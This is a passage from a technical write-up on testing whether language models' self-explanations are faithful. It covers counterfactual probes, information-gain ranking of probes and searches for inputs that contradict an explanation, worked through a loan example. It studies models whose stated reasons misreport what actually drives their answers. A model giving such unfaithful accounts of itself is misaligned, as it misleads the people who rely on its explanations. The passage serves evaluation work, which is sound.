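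Explanations also help partly by correcting a bias in the simulators. When the target model's answer stayed the same, simulators without the explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, perhaps because an edit looks as though it should matter. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. If few edits in the pool change the answer, explanations will therefore score better partly because they make simulators less likely to predict a change.

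Good averages also hide bad explanations. Depending on the model, all five simulators made the wrong prediction after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although some of the simulators may have been wrong before reading them. In the income data, changing a sensitive trait (race, sex or age) made these errors no more likely. In the breast cancer data, they were 1.8 times as likely when the neighbouring patient differed in whether she had received radiation therapy. NSG also varied greatly by subject, from 6% on the driving dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse, with an NSG of −30%.

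No explanation can reach an NSG of 100% if the target model answers partly at random. In the loan example, the model breaks its rule in 10% of draws, so even a simulator that knows the rule can predict only 90% of them. If the simulator predicts 70% without the explanation, the highest possible NSG is 20 points out of 30, or 67%. Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two models by sampling many answers to each question and finding how often a prediction of the most common answer would be correct. The ceiling was 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models scored about 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

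Real neighbours are coherent and relevant, but they have limits. Unusual cases drop out because they have few neighbours, and a wrong explanation may be hardest to notice in those cases. Balancing the neighbours' true outcomes also doesn't guarantee a balance of the target model's decisions, since a model that approves everyone approves all the neighbours too. Questions written in ordinary prose have no table of features to search for neighbours. For these questions, Mayne and colleagues had a language model edit the concepts, as in Matton's method, but required the result to be possible. NSG was then 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, though these questions concerned social bias, on which explanations had also done badly in the driving dilemmas.

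### Edits that the target model proposes

A tester can also ask the target model how the input would have to change for its answer to change. The tester can then use the proposed change as a probe and check whether the answer changes as the model predicted.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked seven open-weight models to edit inputs from six datasets so that their own answers would change to a given target. In one arithmetic problem about filling a box with sweets, the target was a final weight of 25 pounds. Llama 3.1 70B changed the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem afresh, it answered 26. When the researchers simply asked for an edit, no model succeeded with more than 13% of its edits on school mathematics, while success rates on film review sentiment ranged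 from 42% to 99%. Asking the models to first identify the decisive parts of the problem and then edit only those raised Mistral Small's success on mathematics from 0% to more than 70%, but no other model got above 10%.

The success rate also depends heavily on whether the model can still see the earlier conversation. With the simple request, Mistral Small's edits to the mathematics problems reached the target 0% of the time in a new session and 86% of the time in the old one. The effect was reversed for Llama 3.3 70B on a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, where its edits succeeded 90% of the time in a new session and 77% in the old one. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) also treats a new session as essential.

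Larger models are usually better at proposing edits. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that reversed the model's answer rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. The researchers also asked the models to identify the words behind their answers first and then edit those words. These edits were smaller and overlapped more with the evidence that human annotators had marked, but they reversed the answer less often overall. A tester who chooses edits because they look sensible could therefore end up with worse ones.

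A reversal is often weak evidence that a model understands its own decisions, although Kalyvas and colleagues measure faithfulness by the reversal rate. Changing "terrible" to "great" would reverse almost any model's verdict on a film review. In the loan example, the model might propose the applicant who lacks all three advantages, whom it would deny under R0, R1 or R2.

A failed proposal can be more informative. If the model predicts that lowering the income alone would lead to a denial but still approves, that is evidence against R0. But a model whose explanation omits tenure will probably omit it from its proposed edits too, so these edits are a poor way to look for omissions.

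### Whether the kind of change affects the result

The methods above come from different experiments, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, held the explanations fixed and varied the probes. They made seven sets of follow-up questions from general-knowledge questions in StrategyQA. Language models wrote three of the sets freely, and the other four each used one particular kind of change. Simulators predicted the target model's answers with and without its explanations.

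The table shows results for GPT-4's explanations. The results with people as simulators combine reasoning written before the answer with justifications written afterwards, while those with GPT-4.1 as the simulator cover only the reasoning written before.

| Kind of change | Example | People's accuracy without explanation | People's gain (points) | GPT-4.1's gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
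| Free rewriting by a language model (three sets) | any related yes-or-no question | 46% to 58% | −2 to +1 | +15 to +21 |
| Reversed assumption | would Mount Fuji still stick out if the sea were 4,000 metres higher? | 36% | +4 | +19 |
| Added context | is this animal a good pet, given that it is a wild tiger? | 76% | +6 | +1 |
| Substituted term | "car" becomes "sports car" | 76% | +4 | +15 |
| Changed quantity word | "all birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | +2 | +23 |

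For GPT-4.1, much of the large apparent difference between kinds of change comes from the scoring. GPT-4.1 could decline to guess, and Hong and Roth counted that as a wrong answer. On the questions with a changed quantity word, explanations increased the share it attempted from 39% to 66%, but its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 84% to 85%. Most of the 23-point gain in overall accuracy therefore came from guessing more often.

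The 28 human participants had to guess every time, and explanations improved their accuracy only slightly for every kind of change. With 100 questions of each kind, the largest gain was six more correct predictions. Explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

For people, the kinds of probe did differ in how hard they were to begin with. Without an explanation, people predicted 82% of answers correctly when a quantity word changed, but only 36% when an assumption was reversed. Some of their written comments suggest that explanations didn't help more with reversed assumptions because they often left out the condition that had changed. Explanations helped people most when context was added, but that was where they helped GPT-4.1 least, which already predicted 82% of those answers correctly without one.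 So no kind of probe is best for every simulator. A tester should report results separately for each kind, together with the accuracy without an explanation.

### Single or joint changes

Single-feature probes are worth including because, when changing one feature reliably changes the decision, the tester knows which feature was responsible. But they can mislead, as in the earlier case of the either-or rule, and they can also miss a factor that the explanation omits. Suppose the loan model approves an applicant if income is high and either the postcode is favoured or tenure is long. Changing any one of these features for the original applicant then gives the result that R0 implies. The tester can find the omission only by changing postcode and tenure together, because the model then denies a high earner.

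Of the 127 rules that approve the original applicant and differ from R0, 15 match R0 on all three probes that change one feature. Only one of those 15 also matches R0 on the three probes that change two features. It differs from R0 only in approving an applicant who lacks all three advantages.

Joint changes are harder to interpret, however. If the model denies the applicant with a high income, an unfavoured postcode and short tenure, the tester knows that something other than income matters but not whether it is postcode, tenure or both. There are also far more joint changes to choose from, since 20 features allow 20 single changes but 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. A sensible pool contains all the single changes, which are better for finding out what is wrong with an explanation, plus joint changes based on the explanation, which are better for finding out whether it is faithful. The most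 important joint change keeps every cited factor and changes the rest.

The best distance also depends on the explanation. When Mayne and colleagues allowed neighbours to differ in up to three or five features instead of one, Qwen3-32B's explanations helped simulators less. That is a reason to use close probes when measuring how useful explanations are on average, but a weaker one when testing a claim like "approved because income is high", which, read strictly, covers distant applicants as much as near ones.

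### Realism and reach

Realistic probes show how the model treats the cases it will receive in use, but real data contain only combinations that have already occurred. If almost every high earner in a lender's records also has long tenure, the records will contain few applicants with a high income and a new job, whose cases can distinguish R0 from R2. Such people may still apply in the future.

It therefore helps to distinguish impossible records from unusual ones. A woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40 is impossible, so a model's response to her case is hard to interpret. Mayne and colleagues also object to an edited record of an executive on a low salary, because that combination doesn't occur in the data. This objection is weaker because such executives exist and the staff turnover data are synthetic. Excluding records like this one would make it harder to detect a rule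 that uses seniority as a stand-in for pay.

Odd probes can also help test whether the model is fragile. "Greyish" is a strange word to add to a description of a building, but a real user could write it. If adding it changes the model's answer, the answer depends on something that the explanation omits. The tester should not treat one such reversal as typical, though. A good compromise is to start with a real case, make the change that the test requires, and adjust any details that have to change with it. If the tester shortens an applicant's tenure, for example, the employment history should match.

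### What to admit to the pool

A candidate probe should meet the following conditions before the tester spends any draws on it:

1. **It is possible within the chosen range of inputs.** An unusual case can stay, but a contradictory one can't.
2. **The edit changes what it should and nothing else of substance.** Someone who hasn't seen the instructions, or a second language model, can list the differences between the two versions. If the tester meant to change only the postcode and the new version also sounds less formal, the result will be ambiguous.
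3. **The explanation implies a definite output.** If simulators disagree about what it implies, or would need to know the target model's other beliefs, the probe belongs in a test of some other explanation. The tester should keep count of these rejections, because a vague explanation will cause many of them.
4. **At least one plausible rival implies a different output.** With only R1 and R2 as rivals, this excludes the loan applicants with neither the income nor the postcode.
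5. **The tester has recorded the predictions before seeing the result.** Otherwise it is easy to reinterpret the explanation so that it fits. Each draw should also come from a new session that contains neither the original answer nor the request for an edit.
6. **It isn't a near copy of another probe.** Ten applications that differ only in the applicant's surname mostly repeat one test, unless the surname is what the tester wants to investigate.

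The fourth condition would exclude most random insertions and rewordings, because none of the listed rivals concerns them. These probes still need a reserved share of the pool, since they are among the few that can expose a rule the tester hasn't thought of. For example, an informal version of the original loan application, with the same income, postcode and tenure, would fail the condition under R0, R1 and R2, yet it is the probe that would have revealed the formality rule.

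## Ranking probes by expected information gain

One way to choose which probe in the pool to run first is to estimate how much each would reveal on average and run the one with the highest estimate. The calculation needs a weight for each rule and the chance of each output under each rule. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose at first that the loan tester gives R0 a weight of 50% and R1 and R2 25% each, with no catch-all.

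### Entropy and expected information gain

*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90% chance has 0.469 bits, and a certain event has 0 bits. The tester starts with 1.5 bits of uncertainty about which of the three rules the model follows, and 1 bit about whether the explanation is faithful (the *verdict*).

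The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a probe is the entropy before running it minus the average entropy afterwards:

EIG(x) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | x) H(θ | y, x), summed over the possible outputs y

Here x is the probe, y is the target model's output, and θ is whatever the tester wants to know. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) credits this measure to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

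For the applicant with a high income, an unfavoured postcode and short tenure, the tester puts the chance of approval at 50%. An approval would raise the weight of R0 from 50% to 90%, and a denial would lower it to 10%. Either way, uncertainty about the verdict would fall from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, so the probe's expected gain is 0.531 bits.

There is an easier way to calculate this. The output tells the tester exactly as much about θ as θ would tell them about the output, because both quantities equal H(θ) + H(y) − H(θ, y). The formula can therefore be turned round:

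EIG(x) = H(y | x) − Σ P(θ) H(y | x, θ), summed over the hypotheses θ

Expected information gain also equals the entropy of the predicted output minus its average entropy under each hypothesis. For the same applicant, the predicted output is a fair coin flip (1 bit) and each rule leaves 0.469 bits of randomness, so the gain is again 0.531 bits. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) recommended this form for systems that choose their own training examples. It avoids recalculating the weights for every possible output of every candidate, and entropies are much easier to calculate for a few outputs than for a large set of hypotheses.

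A good probe makes the first term of the rearranged formula high and the second low. The first is high when the tester can't predict the output, and the second is low when each hypothesis, taken alone, makes a confident prediction. Both can hold only if confident hypotheses disagree with each other, which is why Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD).

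Dropping the second term simplifies the calculation but can select useless probes. If a loan application is so garbled that the model approves it half the time under every rule, the output is as unpredictable as possible, but the expected gain is zero. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game of 20 Questions in which a player has to identify a famous person. "Is this person European?" and "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" both have unpredictable answers, with entropies of 0.97 and 0.89 bits. But someone who knew who the person was could easily answer the first question and would still be guessing on the second, so the expected gains are 0.80 and 0.01 bits.

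### The verdict and the rule

A tester can rank probes by how much they reveal about which rule the model follows, or just about whether the explanation is faithful. For the second ranking, the tester first merges the rival rules into one hypothesis, "the explanation is unfaithful", whose prediction is the weighted average of the rivals' predictions. If only the income changes, R1 gives a 90% chance of approval and R2 gives 10%, so the merged hypothesis gives 50%. The table shows both rankings for the seven possible changes to the original application.

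| What changes | Chance of approval under R0, R1, R2 | Bits about the rule | Bits about the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postcode and tenure | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Income | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.412 | 0.147 |
| Income and tenure | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.412 | 0.147 |
| Postcode | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.412 | 0.147 |
| Tenure | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.412 | 0.147 |
| Income and postcode | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
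| All three | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Changing only the income gives almost as much information about the rule as changing postcode and tenure together, but little more than a quarter as much about the verdict. The other 0.27 bits from changing the income would help to tell R1 from R2, which doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to know whether the explanation is faithful. The quantity to maximise is therefore information about the verdict.

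Houlsby and colleagues give a general formula for this situation. They divide the unknowns into parameters of interest and nuisance parameters, and average over the nuisance parameters before calculating either entropy. In the loan example, the verdict is the parameter of interest, and which rival the model follows is a nuisance parameter.

Ranking probes by what they reveal about the model's rule, rather than about whether the explanation is faithful, can waste many probes. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) describes a case that translates easily to explanations. Suppose there are 100 equally likely rules, only one of which makes the explanation faithful, and each probe shows whether the model follows one particular rule. Every probe gives the same expected information about the rule, so a tester who ranks them that way may run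 about 50 on average before reaching the one that checks the faithful rule. Ranking by information about the verdict puts that probe first, and its result settles whether the explanation is faithful.

The same question comes up for numerical details. Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, split expected information gain into two parts when fitting scientific equations to data:

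total information = information about the family + information about its parameters

A *family* is a form of equation, such as a straight line, and its *parameters* are the numbers in it, such as the slope. The rule "approve if income is above some cut-off" is also a family, and the cut-off is its parameter. If the explanation says only that income was high, the exact cut-off is a nuisance parameter, and testing applicants with incomes between £30,000 and £50,000 could reveal a lot about it without settling whether postcode matters. But if the explanation states a cut-off of £50,000, testing the same applicants helps to decide whether the explanation is faithful.

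### Choosing the next probe

After each draw, the tester updates the weights and ranks the probes again. Suppose the tester has run the model once on the applicant with the unfavoured postcode and short tenure. The weights of R0, R1 and R2 are then 90%, 5% and 5% after an approval, or 10%, 45% and 45% after a denial. The table compares another draw of the same probe with a draw of one that changes only the original applicant's income.

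| First result | Next probe | Bits about the rule | Bits about the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval | Same probe again | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Approval | Income only | 0.115 | 0.062 |
| Denial | Same probe again | 0.211 | 0.211 |
| Denial | Income only | 0.526 | 0.048 |

After a denial, the two rankings put different probes first. The tester is fairly sure that the explanation is unfaithful but has no idea which rival is right, so changing the income gives the most information about the rule but very little about the verdict. The main remaining doubt about the verdict is whether the denial was one of the 10% of draws that go against the rule, and repeating the probe is the best way to check. A tester who later wants to correct the explanation can switch to ranking probes by information about the rule.

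This advice to repeat the probe depends on leaving out the catch-all. With the earlier weights, which put 10% on the catch-all, changing postcode and tenure together still ranks first, with an expected gain of 0.420 bits about the verdict. After one approval, repeating that probe and changing only the income are practically tied, at 0.092 and 0.094 bits. After two approvals, changing only the income ranks higher, at 0.064 bits compared with 0.004 for a repeat.

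The drop is steep because repeats can't separate R0 from the unlisted rules that also approve this applicant. The tester doesn't need a separate rule for when to move on, because the catch-all already makes the ranking account for that. The catch-all also gives the two applicants who lack both the income and the postcode a nonzero expected gain. Running the one with long tenure first has an expected gain of 0.010 bits, because about half of the unlisted rules approve that applicant and R0 doesn't.

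### Planning one step at a time

A *greedy* strategy picks the best next probe, observes the result and picks again, without accounting for what later probes might add. The alternative is to plan the whole sequence, including what to do after every possible result, but the number of plans grows so quickly that this is impractical for all but tiny problems. Golovin and colleagues note that even finding a plan guaranteed to be close to the best is computationally hard.

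Greedy choice works well when probes have diminishing returns, meaning that a probe never becomes more useful because of what the tester has already learned. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) defines a version of this property for sequences in which each choice depends on earlier results, and proves that a greedy strategy is then competitive with the best possible one. For a set of probes fixed in advance, *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that greedy choice obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best set of the same size. *BALAR* (2026), which studies systems that ask users questions, proves a similar result for adaptive questioning. Its main condition is that the answers are independent of each other once we know what the questions are meant to find out.

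That condition holds for draws in the loan example if the unknown is the rule, but not if the unknown is the verdict. Even if the tester knows that the explanation is unfaithful, one draw helps predict the next because it is evidence about which rival the model follows. So the 63% guarantee covers ranking probes by expected information about the rule, but not the more useful ranking the tester wants, which is by expected information about the verdict.

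Suppose we change the example so that the model never departs from its rule and the pool contains only changes to a single feature. Changing the postcode gives 0.311 bits about the verdict, and so does changing the tenure. Together they give a full bit, because the explanation is faithful if and only if the model approves both applicants. This is more than the sum of their separate gains, so a ranking of single probes underestimates both.

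Golovin and colleagues show how badly a greedy strategy can perform. In their example, each hypothesis has a binary code. One test reveals a key, and other tests each reveal one digit of the code, which may be flipped depending on the key. The key test alone gives no information about the code, and neither do the digit tests without the key. A greedy strategy therefore ignores them all and checks the codes one by one. With 1,024 codes, it needs more than 500 tests on average, although the key test and ten digit tests would be enough.

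Their solution, EC², draws a line between every pair of hypotheses that would lead to different verdicts. Each line's weight is the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities. A result removes a line if it rules out the hypothesis at either end, and the tester picks the probe expected to remove the most weight. The loan example without randomness has two lines, from R0 to R1 and from R0 to R2. Changing postcode and tenure together always removes both, while changing only the income removes 62.5% of the weight on average.

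When all probes take equal effort, EC² needs on average at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times as many as the best strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. This bound is useful for large problems but weak for small ones. With the catch-all spread over 125 rules, the factor is about 15, which is too loose to help someone who plans to run ten probes. The basic version also assumes that results are not random. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when results are random, even running every test may leave some lines in place.

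For most audits, the joint changes already in the pool are probably enough precaution, because one such probe can replace several separate probes. If every probe scores low on its own, the tester can also score pairs of probes, which doesn't require running the target model.

### Earlier uses of the same idea

Scientists have long looked for experiments where their theories predict different results. Yuh and colleagues give the example of a drug that slows an enzyme. The drug may compete with the molecule that the enzyme acts on, or attach to the enzyme somewhere else. Both theories can fit the first measurements equally well, but they predict different reaction rates when the molecule is abundant, so scientists should measure the rate under that condition.

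George Box and William Hill applied this reasoning to rival models of physical mechanisms in 1967, in a paper that both Yuh and colleagues and *EvoSCM* (2026) cite for their methods. In EvoSCM, an AI agent maintains several causal theories and picks the intervention on which their predictions diverge most. T-optimal design, which Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov introduced in 1975, treats one model as true and looks for measurements that even the best-fitting version of its rival gets wrong. This helps when a rival has adjustable parameters. For example, moving a rival's income cut-off can make its predictions match the explanation's for many applicants.

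The best-known related method in machine learning is query by committee, from 1992. As *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes it, several models vote on each unlabelled example, and a person labels the ones on which the models disagree most. A tester could use the explanation and its rivals as the committee. Counting votes is quick, but unlike BALD, it doesn't distinguish a rule that gives a 51% chance of approval from one that gives 99%.

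The closest match may be *Controversial stimuli* (2019), in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte compared neural networks as models of human vision. Two networks may agree on nearly all ordinary photographs, so those photographs can't show which one classifies images more like a person. The researchers therefore started from a noise image and adjusted it until the networks disagreed about what it showed. Any answer a person then gives is evidence against at least one of the networks, and nobody needs to know the "correct" label. Likewise, a probe on which R0 and a rival disagree can test them without the tester knowing whether the applicant deserves the loan. The main difference is that a language model's output varies between draws, so one response can make a rule less likely but can't refute it.

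### Evidence that calculation beats judgement

A tester could also ask a capable language model to suggest a good probe instead of calculating expected information gain. Several recent experiments compare the two approaches, but none of them is about explanations.

Choudhury and colleagues tested their method, BED-LLM, on the game 20 Questions. One language model asked the questions, and another, which knew the target, answered them. The questioner lists possible targets, discards any that conflict with earlier answers, and proposes a varied set of questions. It then estimates the answer to each question for each possible target, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The targets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. The table gives average success rates over the three sets and six language models.

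| How the questioner chose | Success rate after 20 questions |
| --- | --- |
| Asked directly for an informative question | 30% |
| Judged which of the same candidate questions was best | 39% |
| Highest entropy of the predicted answer | 58% |
| Highest expected information gain | 71% |
| Highest expected information gain, without discarding inconsistent targets | 27% |

Judging the candidates by intuition was only slightly better than inventing a question from scratch, so most of the benefit came from the calculation. Leaving out the second term of the formula lowered the score by 13 points. The most important result for a tester, in the last row, is that the calculation gave no benefit when the list of hypotheses contained targets that earlier answers had already ruled out.

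*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses real biology, and its task is closer to reaching a verdict on a single claim. Each case has one hypothesis, such as "this drug reduces the activity of this gene in this type of cell", and a pool of 16 related experiments with hidden results. The chooser picks one experiment at a time. The researchers trained one model, Ibis0, to give accurate probabilities that a hypothesis is true, and another to generate possible results for each experiment. They combined the two to calculate each experiment's expected information gain.

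Across 512 cases in each of three fields, the first experiment chosen this way yielded 0.155 bits. Using real results from other experiments in place of imagined ones yielded 0.131. When models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were asked to pick an experiment directly, none got more than 0.062, and random choice got 0.023. The calculated choice was about 2.5 times as informative as the best prompted one. Ibis0 did no better than the other models when asked to pick directly, so good probabilities helped only when used in the formula.

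The factor of 2.5 is probably somewhat too high, because Igoe and colleagues measured the information with a version of Ibis0, which favored the method that relied on Ibis0's beliefs. On their other measure, the probability assigned to the true answer, the calculated choice was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. In one of the three fields, the two approaches were statistically tied even on information.

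Yuh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 propose equations for simulated systems, while a separate program fitted them to the data and chose the next experiment. On the two benchmarks where they compared ways of choosing experiments, targeting the equation family and its parameters together gave the lowest final prediction error, though on one benchmark the other methods, including random choice, did nearly as well. Their goal was to predict new measurements, which requires accurate parameters as well as the right equation, so this result doesn't contradict the advice to target only the verdict.

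Given 20 observations and 12 equations, one of which was correct, Claude picked the correct equation 79.3% of the time. Using Bayes' rule to compare how well each equation accounted for the data picked the correct one 84.8% of the time. The gap is modest, but it again supports using the language model to propose hypotheses and arithmetic to compare them.

Strong models can sometimes choose experiments well unaided. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), language models chose experiments to identify the mechanism of a chemical reaction. They were compared with two standard algorithms, Bayesian optimization and one that spreads experiments evenly over the possible conditions. After five rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than both algorithms, while Qwen3-32B was less accurate than both. Neither algorithm ranks experiments by expected information gain over the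 rival mechanisms, so the result doesn't show that the models would beat such a ranking.

Two studies address problems similar in form to the tester's. In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), Piriyakulkij and colleagues study Zendo, a game in which the player works out a hidden yes-or-no rule about arrangements of coloured blocks by asking whether particular arrangements follow it. Replacing the blocks with loan applicants gives roughly the task of finding a decision rule. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a method for tasks like this. A language model proposes a limited number of experiments, because scoring every possible one is infeasible, and the method ranks them by expected information gain over hypotheses written in ordinary language.

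Researchers have also used information gain to choose altered inputs for explaining a model. Tools such as LIME explain a decision by altering the input at random many times and fitting a simple approximation to the results, so two runs can give different explanations. *Select Wisely and Explain* (2021) and *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) instead choose the altered inputs by how much they are expected to reveal about the approximation. These methods build a new explanation rather than test an existing one.

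As of December 2026, no published study appears to choose probes for a faithfulness test by how much information they are expected to give about the verdict. Mayne and colleagues chose their real neighbouring cases for closeness. In Karvonen and colleagues' pipeline, an AI investigator chooses and runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. The case for ranking faithfulness probes by expected information gain is therefore an inference from related fields. This inference seems fairly safe because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the hypotheses are about, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

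### Wrong weights and wrong predictions

Wrong weights or wrong predictions can make the ranking wrong, though wrong weights are often the smaller problem. If R0, R1 and R2 are the only rules, changing postcode and tenure together is the only probe on which both rivals disagree with R0. Changing the rules' weights alters this probe's score, but no other probe is ever more informative about the verdict. With a longer list of rivals there may be no such probe, and the weights then matter more. A tester can check how much they matter by ranking the pool under two or three sets of weights, and can favour probes that do well under all of them.

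Language models are an unreliable source of weights. Igoe and colleagues found that the probabilities given by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored no better than answering 50% every time, within statistical error. Every model they tested also overreacted to new evidence, and one changed its beliefs about eight times as much as the results justified. Choudhury and colleagues gave equal weight to every hypothesis that survived the check against earlier answers, because they found that language models tend to be overconfident in a small number of hypotheses. A tester can let a language model suggest rival hypotheses, but should set the weights explicitly and update them with Bayes' rule.

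Wrong predictions do more damage. Suppose the tester assumes that the loan model departs from its rule in 10% of draws, but the true rate is 30%. The best probe then yields 0.119 bits, not 0.531. The tester will also become too confident. After three approvals, they will put the probability that the explanation is faithful at 99.9%, when it should be 93%. Running the original application several times helps catch this error. All the rules imply approval for that application, so the share of denials shows how often the model departs from its rule, though the rate could differ for other applicants.

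Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, offer a more general protection. They treat the choice of experiment as a game against an opponent, "nature", who can alter both the weights and the predictions within a set limit so as to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The experimenter picks the design with the best worst case. The solution replaces expected information gain with a more cautious measure. For a probe x, it is

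robust gain = α/(α − 1) · log₂ Σ [Σ P(θ) P(y | x, θ)^α]^(1/α)

where the outer sum is over outputs and the inner one over hypotheses. The number α, between 0 and 1, expresses how far the tester trusts their own model. Near 1, the formula gives the ordinary expected information gain, and near 0 every probe is worthless. The matching way to update is to raise each likelihood to the power α before applying Bayes' rule.

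With α at one half, changing postcode and tenure together has an expected gain of 0.322 bits about the verdict, and changing only the income has 0.078, so the order stays the same but the update is smaller. One approval now raises the tester's confidence in R0 from 50% to 75% instead of 90%, and three raise it to 96%. Abdulsamad and colleagues describe choosing α as a modelling decision to make before seeing any data, like choosing prior weights. A tester who picks α afterwards could make the evidence look as strong or as weak as they liked.

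This kind of caution can't make up for a missing hypothesis. In the earlier example, where the model approves every formally written application, R0, R1 and R2 all give the informal version of the original the same 90% chance of approval, so the expected gain from probing with it is zero whatever the weights and α. Adding the catch-all doesn't help, because the 125 unlisted rules also depend only on income, postcode and tenure, which are the same in both versions. The tester will run that probe only if they add a rule about writing style or set aside some draws for inputs that the ranking would never choose.

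## Searching for inputs on which the explanation fails

A tester can also search directly for an input on which the target model's output contradicts the explanation, instead of ranking a fixed pool. This doesn't require a list of rival explanations. Suppose the loan model really approves any formally written application. A search that rewords the original in many ways will probably produce an informal version, which the model will deny despite the applicant's high income. The tester then knows the strict explanation is wrong, even if they hadn't thought of writing style beforehand.

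### What the search should maximise

As before, h(x) is the output that a simulator infers from the explanation for probe x, and ⊥ means "cannot tell". If f(x) is the target model's output in one draw and x₀ is the original input, the search tries to

maximise P(f(x) ≠ h(x)), subject to h(x) ≠ ⊥, x being realistic, and d(x, x₀) ≤ δ

where d measures the distance between two inputs and δ is the largest distance allowed. Without the limit on realism, the search could return contradictory records. The limit on distance keeps it near the decision in question, and can be looser for a strict explanation like R0.

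Maximising disagreement can favour useless probes. The model approves the garbled application half the time whichever rule it follows, so if the application comes from a high earner, it has a 50% chance of contradicting R0. The applicant with a high income, an unfavoured postcode and short tenure has the same chance when R0, R1 and R2 have weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, but only that applicant's result is informative about the verdict.

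The problem is worst when the explanation is faithful, because there is then no real failure to find. A model that follows R0 still contradicts it in 10% of draws on any clear application and in 50% on the garbled one, so the search will lead to garbled inputs. The tester should therefore look for inputs on which the model contradicts the explanation consistently, not just often.

Searches also produce false alarms. If the tester tries 100 clear applications once each, a model that follows R0 will contradict it on about ten. If the tester retests those ten with five new draws each and counts a failure only when at least four of the five contradict R0, the expected number of false alarms drops from ten to less than 0.005. The garbled application would still count as a failure 19% of the time, so an important failure warrants more than five new draws.

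When a search finds no failures, how strongly that supports the explanation depends on how likely the search was to expose an unfaithful one. Suppose the tester starts out 50% confident that the explanation is faithful, and the search never flags a faithful explanation. If the search would expose 80% of unfaithful explanations, finding nothing raises the tester's confidence to 83%. If it would expose only 20%, confidence rises to 56%.

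### A trained editor

The 2023 word-insertion test by Atanasova and colleagues included an early search of this kind. They trained a small language model, T5-base, as an editor. During training, they hid up to three consecutive words of an input, and the editor learned to restore them from the rest of the input and the target model's answer. To search for failures, they gave the editor a different answer, so it proposed words to fit that answer. It tried four insertions at each of four random positions. They counted an insertion as a failure if it changed the target model's answer but didn't appear in the model's explanation.

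They compared the editor with a baseline that inserted random adjectives and adverbs, again with four candidates at each of four positions. The table gives the results for one of their four target models, on sentence pairs like the one about the tall person in a suit.

| Source of insertions | Inputs on which an insertion changed the answer | Share of those where the explanation omitted it | Failures as a share of all inputs |
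| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random words | 39% | 60% | 23% |
| Trained editor | 57% | 46% | 26% |
| Both | 65% | 53% | 35% |

The editor was much better than random insertion at changing the answer but only slightly better at finding failures, because the explanations mentioned the editor's words more often. The editor was designed only to change the answer, and a change that the explanation accounts for is not a failure. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the explanations mentioned the random words less often because those words were rarer in the dataset. The two methods together found more failures than either did alone, so testers have good reason to keep some random insertions even when they have a better search method.

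For the same test, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used a GPT model to write 20 different insertions for each input, so training a special editor is no longer necessary.

Atanasova and colleagues also used a test that needs almost no searching. It builds a new input from the explanation itself. In one example, a model was asked whether people talking outside a building were having a chat before work. It answered "neutral", explaining that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when the researchers gave it only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second follows from the first. On a common-sense dataset, models' answers to inputs built this way contradicted between 23% and 40% of their explanations, depending on the model. The method works only when an explanation contains statements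 complete enough to reuse.

### Finding the decision boundary with few queries

For ordinary text, a typical search swaps keywords until the decision changes, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* describes. When the input is a table of features, the usual aim is to find the smallest change that reverses the decision. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, do this with few queries by minimising a cost:

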